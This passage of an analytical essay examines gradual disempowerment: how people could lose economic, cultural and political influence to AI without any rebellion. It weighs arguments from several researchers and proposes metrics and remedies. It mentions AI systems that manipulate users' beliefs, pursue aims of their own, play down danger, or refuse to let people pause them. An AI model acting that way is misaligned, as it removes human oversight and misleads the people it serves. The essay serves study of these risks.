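3. Competition punishes companies and countries that keep people in charge.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
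5. People could therefore lose their influence for good without any AI system rebelling.

Someone can find each of the five steps plausible and still think the outcome unlikely. If each step has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The 70% is invented, and a 17% chance of an irreversible loss would still be alarming.

### Relative and absolute loss

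Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a smaller share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people decide how to use 90 of it. If the economy then grows to 400, people could direct more output than before but a smaller share of the total.

| | Size of the economy | Share people direct | Amount people direct |
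|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Relative loss only | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Absolute loss as well | 400 | 20% | 80 |

In the second row, people direct a third more than before, but their share of the total is only a third of what it was. If their share fell below 22.5% (90/400), they would direct less than they did at the start. They wouldn't necessarily go hungry at that point, but they would be closer to it.

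The smaller share matters even when the amount has grown, because people compete with others for land, energy and political attention. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI companies could outbid people for such resources. If people spend half of their 120 on things whose price doubles, that 60 buys only what 30 bought before. Their 120 is then worth 90, which erases the whole gain.

A total for all people can also hide losses among some of them. Suppose the richest 1% directed 30 of the original 90 and now direct 100 of the 120, so that everyone else has gone from directing 60 to directing 20.

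As the economy grows, people can direct a smaller share of it without directing less in absolute terms. If it grew to 10,000 units, they would need less than 1% of it to keep directing 90 units. Whether they got that share would depend on whoever controlled the rest.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that pay for work has made up around 60% of output for over a century. Most people can spend because somebody pays them to do useful work. Governments have depended on people too. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and states that needed soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

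The paper uses oil states as an example of governments that depend less on their citizens. They can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, and many listen to them less. But researchers disagree about how general this is. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries back to 1800 and reported in 2011 that finding oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison may therefore be more worrying for countries with weak institutions.

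Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet many democracies spend more on them than on any other group, largely because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that favours recognising companies run by AI, argues that people would likewise keep the power to vote, regulate AI and tax what it earns. However, pensioners live in a state that still needs their children to work and staff its offices. A vote is also worth less if the government can ignore the result. One obstacle to that so far has been that soldiers and police may refuse to help, and an automated security force would remove it. This seems a stronger reason for concern than the loss of income tax.

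Owners have legal control as well. The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), notes that if people's wages disappear and AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could quickly make more AI systems, which would push those wages down, and people could tax what remained.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landowners lost power to industrialists although they kept their land. Suppose a family owns 10% of a country's wealth, and its fortune grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 10%. After 20 years the family is 80% richer, but its share has fallen to 2.9%. Davidson answers that owners would have very capable AI to invest for them, so they need not be stuck with slow-growing assets. That works if the AI is trustworthy and the owner has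 something to invest. Many people have little beyond their wages, and Davidson agrees that economic power could become far more concentrated. His objection therefore counters the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it gives most people little reason to expect to keep theirs.

### How quickly could AI remove the need?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread through the economy over decades. Factories took about that long to benefit from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and work. Slow adoption would give firms, courts and regulators time to find and correct problems.

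Recent evidence is mixed. Few UK finance firms let AI agents act with little human involvement, but Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by its models has risen fast. Adoption may be slow where mistakes are expensive and regulators are watching, and fast inside the companies that build the technology. But if each step in adoption makes the next one harder to refuse, spreading the steps over 40 years may only postpone the problem.

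Change could also be gradual in one industry and sudden in another. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which the pattern depends on how production responds to improvements in AI. In one case, firms combine people and machines and gradually reduce the human share. In the other, each firm is entirely human or entirely automated, and the human firms disappear once automated production becomes cheaper. Suppose a human firm can make a chair for €100 and an automated one for €101. A 2% fall in the automated firm's costs could close every human firm in the industry. A ministry that tracks only jobs would get no warning, so it should also compare the costs of the two kinds of firm.

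People also supply companies with savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which automated companies can pay for their own expansion without those savings. Suppose these companies earn €100 billion a year and reinvest 40%, but need €50 billion for new machines. They have to raise the other €10 billion from workers' savings. Once their earnings reach €125 billion, they no longer need workers' savings. In the model, this point is separate from the disappearance of human jobs, so people could lose their influence as savers while many of them still had work.

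### Does competition punish those who keep people in charge?

The pressure that pushes a doubtful bank to automate its lending can also push a company to automate all of its jobs. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an imaginary hammer company where robots could do the factory work and AI agents could run the office. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this process, but they also say that adopting AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrating AI into command systems are increasingly essential for military strength.

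But competition has not removed every costly rule. Rich countries ban child labour although it is cheap. US and European regulators require two pilots on large passenger planes, although an autopilot does most of the flying. The rule applies to all competing airlines, so it puts none of them at a disadvantage. Rules can also spread between countries. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. Critch himself notes that competitors have sometimes raced to adopt higher standards.

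How much a country loses by keeping people in charge depends largely on whether the rule has a fixed cost or slows growth. If the rule costs 1% of output, the country will always be 1% poorer than a similar country without it, and it can probably afford that. If the rule cuts growth from 6% a year to 3%, the other country's economy will be twice as large after 24 years. Requiring two pilots on a plane has a fixed cost. Requiring people to understand every result before research can continue might slow growth. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value is lost to a rule, the more companies will gain by getting round it.

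Another objection is that AI that serves its users would warn them before they lost control. Davidson thinks the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would want such truthful advice and act on it. But loyal advice to each of them separately may not be enough. Suppose two companies each have an AI manager that discusses its decisions with the board every week, and these meetings slow both companies down.

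| Annual profit | Rival keeps the meetings | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the meetings | €10 million | €6 million |
| Company drops them | €12 million | €7 million |

Whatever its rival does, each company earns more without the meetings, so each AI manager can honestly advise its board to drop them. If both boards follow this advice, both companies earn €7 million instead of €10 million and know less about what their managers are doing. To avoid this, the companies need a law that binds both, or an agreement and a way for each to check that the other is keeping it.

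Davidson expects the leading countries and companies to reach such agreements, because there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. His argument is more convincing for two governments than for thousands of hammer companies. Competition law may prevent the companies from making an agreement themselves, though a government can regulate them. A good test will be whether countries keep their first expensive rules on human control after a rival drops its own.

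### Do the losses reinforce one another?

Institutions might correct one another, since a government can regulate companies and voters can replace a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. Even a well-meant remedy may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

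Culture is the third part of the argument. Harmful ideas have always spread through people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. If AI systems write and pass on most texts, an idea could spread even if it ruined the people who believed it. Davidson thinks this is one of the paper's best points but replies that people will still choose what to read and watch as long as they have the money. They may also copy those who are visibly doing well. But that takes time, and an addictive app can reach a large audience before its effects are obvious.

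Jedlička (2026), a philosopher in Prague, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. Yet people have often organised against new technologies and changed how others used them. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause strikes, new political parties or serious conflict before the technology arrives.

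A loss of human influence in one institution can grow by causing losses in others. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and every point lost in one institution causes the loss of another *r* points elsewhere. The total loss is 10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² and so on, which comes to 10/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1 and grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. With *r* at 0.9, the total is 100 points. If protests, elections and new laws win back 0.4 points for every point lost, *r* falls to 0.5 and the total to 20 points.

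Nobody has measured anything like *r* for a whole society. Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss why people might fail to resist. For example, a government with good AI surveillance could break up protests before they grew. His historical comparisons are illustrations and don't show that resistance would succeed or make matters safer. But he is right that forecasts should include resistance, because leaving it out makes the loss of control look more certain than it is.

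### Could people take control back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone is not enough. Most cities depend on electricity, but their residents can still change who runs the grid and how. The paper also points out that someone has to judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, so two careful observers could disagree about the same country.

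So far, governments have been able to reverse course, as the UK did quickly with its exam algorithm and Australia did slowly with Robodebt. Davidson thinks most work on a slow loss of control can wait, because people will have time to understand what is happening and better AI to help them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue, in effect, that waiting makes control harder to regain. Like the bank whose loan officers had lost their skills, a society may become too dependent on the systems to switch them off.

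A period of partial human control might not last long. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo earlier harm, and that if they had already lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker. If so, people may have less time to act than the word "gradual" suggests.

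Davidson guesses that people as a whole losing control, even though AI does what its users want, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He calls his notes very rough, and the figure is his own judgement after a few days of work. He also tried to make the best case for the opposite view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people get ahead by letting AI systems spend some of their time pursuing worthless aims of their own. People then adopt beliefs that excuse this, and they prefer AI that plays down the danger. A few still use truthful AI, but the others take its warnings as an attack on their status. The scenario depends more on people preferring not to know about the danger than on AI deceiving them. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

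### What to measure

Researchers have not agreed on how to detect gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition and suggests following the same institutions over time, because each loss of control may be too small to notice. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, the share of popular culture that people create, and AI's role in writing laws.

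None of these figures is enough by itself. Some official measures of labour's share of US income began falling around 2000, long before LLMs could have caused the decline. Laws were also growing longer and more complicated before AI helped draft them. And if AI systems write half of a country's laws but parliament can still change any of them, people may have lost very little control.

Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a US research organisation, has built a model of loss of control with the mathematician Alvin Moon. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he describes three ways people could lose control. Institutions can automate people out of decisions, AI systems can become members of the groups that decide, or AI can choose the options that people see. He suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how much authority AI systems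 have. The override rate needs to be compared with decisions that people make without AI, as the two banks with the same rate showed.

Control over which options people see is the hardest kind to notice. Suppose there are 20 reasonable plans for a town square, and an AI system reduces them to three for the council. If it picked them at random, the plan the council would have liked best would be among the three 15% of the time. A good system would do much better, but the councillors can't tell from the three plans whether theirs does. To check, the town could ask a few people to draw up a list without AI for a random sample of decisions, and see how often the council prefers something the AI left out.

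Researchers have begun to measure whether AI disempowers individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. That rate is low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 such cases daily. Users also tended to rate these conversations more favourably, so training models on user approval could make the problem worse. The study did not count following advice as disempowerment by itself. It could not track what people did afterwards, and severe cases in private life do not show that anyone is losing influence over the state.

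*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a formal index of one person's disempowerment as what she could have achieved at the beginning without an AI adviser, minus what her behaviour can now be expected to achieve. If she could have reached 60 alone and is now expected to reach 45, the index is 15. If good advice raises the expected result to 75, the index is −15. Both results are measured against her original goals, because otherwise an adviser could improve its score by persuading her to want less. The model does not cover changes in her goals, and in practice it would be hard to know what she could have achieved alone.

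For a whole society, changes over several years would be more informative than any single figure:

| What to observe | Would support the argument | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and rights | Governments collect less tax from wages and then cut services or rights | Services and rights hold up without those taxes |
| Rules that keep people in charge | Countries drop them when rivals gain an advantage | The rules survive, or rivals adopt them |
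| Attempts to take tasks back from AI | They become slower and fail more often | Institutions keep succeeding at a bearable cost |
| Options that reach decision-makers | AI often leaves out options that people would prefer | People working without AI seldom find anything better |
| Control of wealth | Even large owners can't change what their companies do | Owners keep control, though fewer people own much |

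The last row separates gradual disempowerment from concentration of power, because the two call for different remedies. If a few owners still control the companies, legislators can change the rules on ownership or break up the companies. But if even the owners cannot change what the companies do, an order to the owners may have no effect.

Consumer markets also need monitoring. Hadfield and Koh explain that when AI agents shop for people and misjudge what they want, prices may still reflect people's wishes if there are many buyers and the agents' mistakes are independent, so that they cancel out. But if all the agents favour the same marketplace, prices start to reflect that bias. An authority could check for this by comparing what agents buy with what their users choose for themselves from the same goods.

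### What could be done about it

One proposal is to reserve certain decisions for people, such as going to war, passing laws or taking away someone's liberty. Experience with human review suggests that approval achieves little when the reviewer has no time to think. A ministry with 8,000 hours of senior staff time a year could spend 2.4 minutes on each of 200,000 decisions or 40 hours on each of 200. The second choice gives people real control over a few important matters, including the rules that AI systems apply to the rest. The officials would also need their own sources and the freedom to ask for options they weren't given. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mainly as stopgaps, because competitors will be tempted to evade them.

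Legislators could also forbid AI systems from owning property, or restrict their role in markets and politics. A ban on ownership is fairly easy to write and would prevent wealth from formally passing to AI systems, but it would not affect a human owner who approves whatever an AI manager proposes. The ban also conflicts with the idea of recognising AI-run companies so that courts can hold them liable. In the model of the AI adviser, a fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits one part of the person's loss, but someone would have to turn that cap into a rule regulators could enforce.

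Taxing AI profits and sharing the money would deal with lost wages more directly, though it would make people dependent on the government. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies might reduce that dependence, but only if politicians cannot easily take the income away. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget. A constitutional guarantee would be safer than an ordinary law, and voting shares would give people some influence as well as income.

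Others want to build AI that makes people more capable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with fast negotiations. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and gives an AI system the goal of increasing human power, which it defines as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The paper acknowledges that such a system might manipulate what people believe, take power from some people to give it to others, or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it. Refusing a pause would remove one of the main parts of oversight, even if the system did it to protect people. Developers should therefore design the system so that it cannot weigh people's ability to stop it against its goal.

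A more modest aim is for AI to improve people's own judgement, for example by showing a voter the best arguments against her view. People may not choose such AI, since users in *Who's in Charge?* tended to approve of conversations that could mislead them. They could also easily mistake dependence on AI for better judgement. A legislature could test for this by giving a randomly chosen half of a citizens' panel an AI adviser for three months. It would then ask the whole panel to assess, without AI, a new bill in which experts had planted 20 flaws. If the adviser's users found 12 flaws on average and the others found nine, the adviser would have improved its users' judgement. If its users found only six, they would have come to depend on it.
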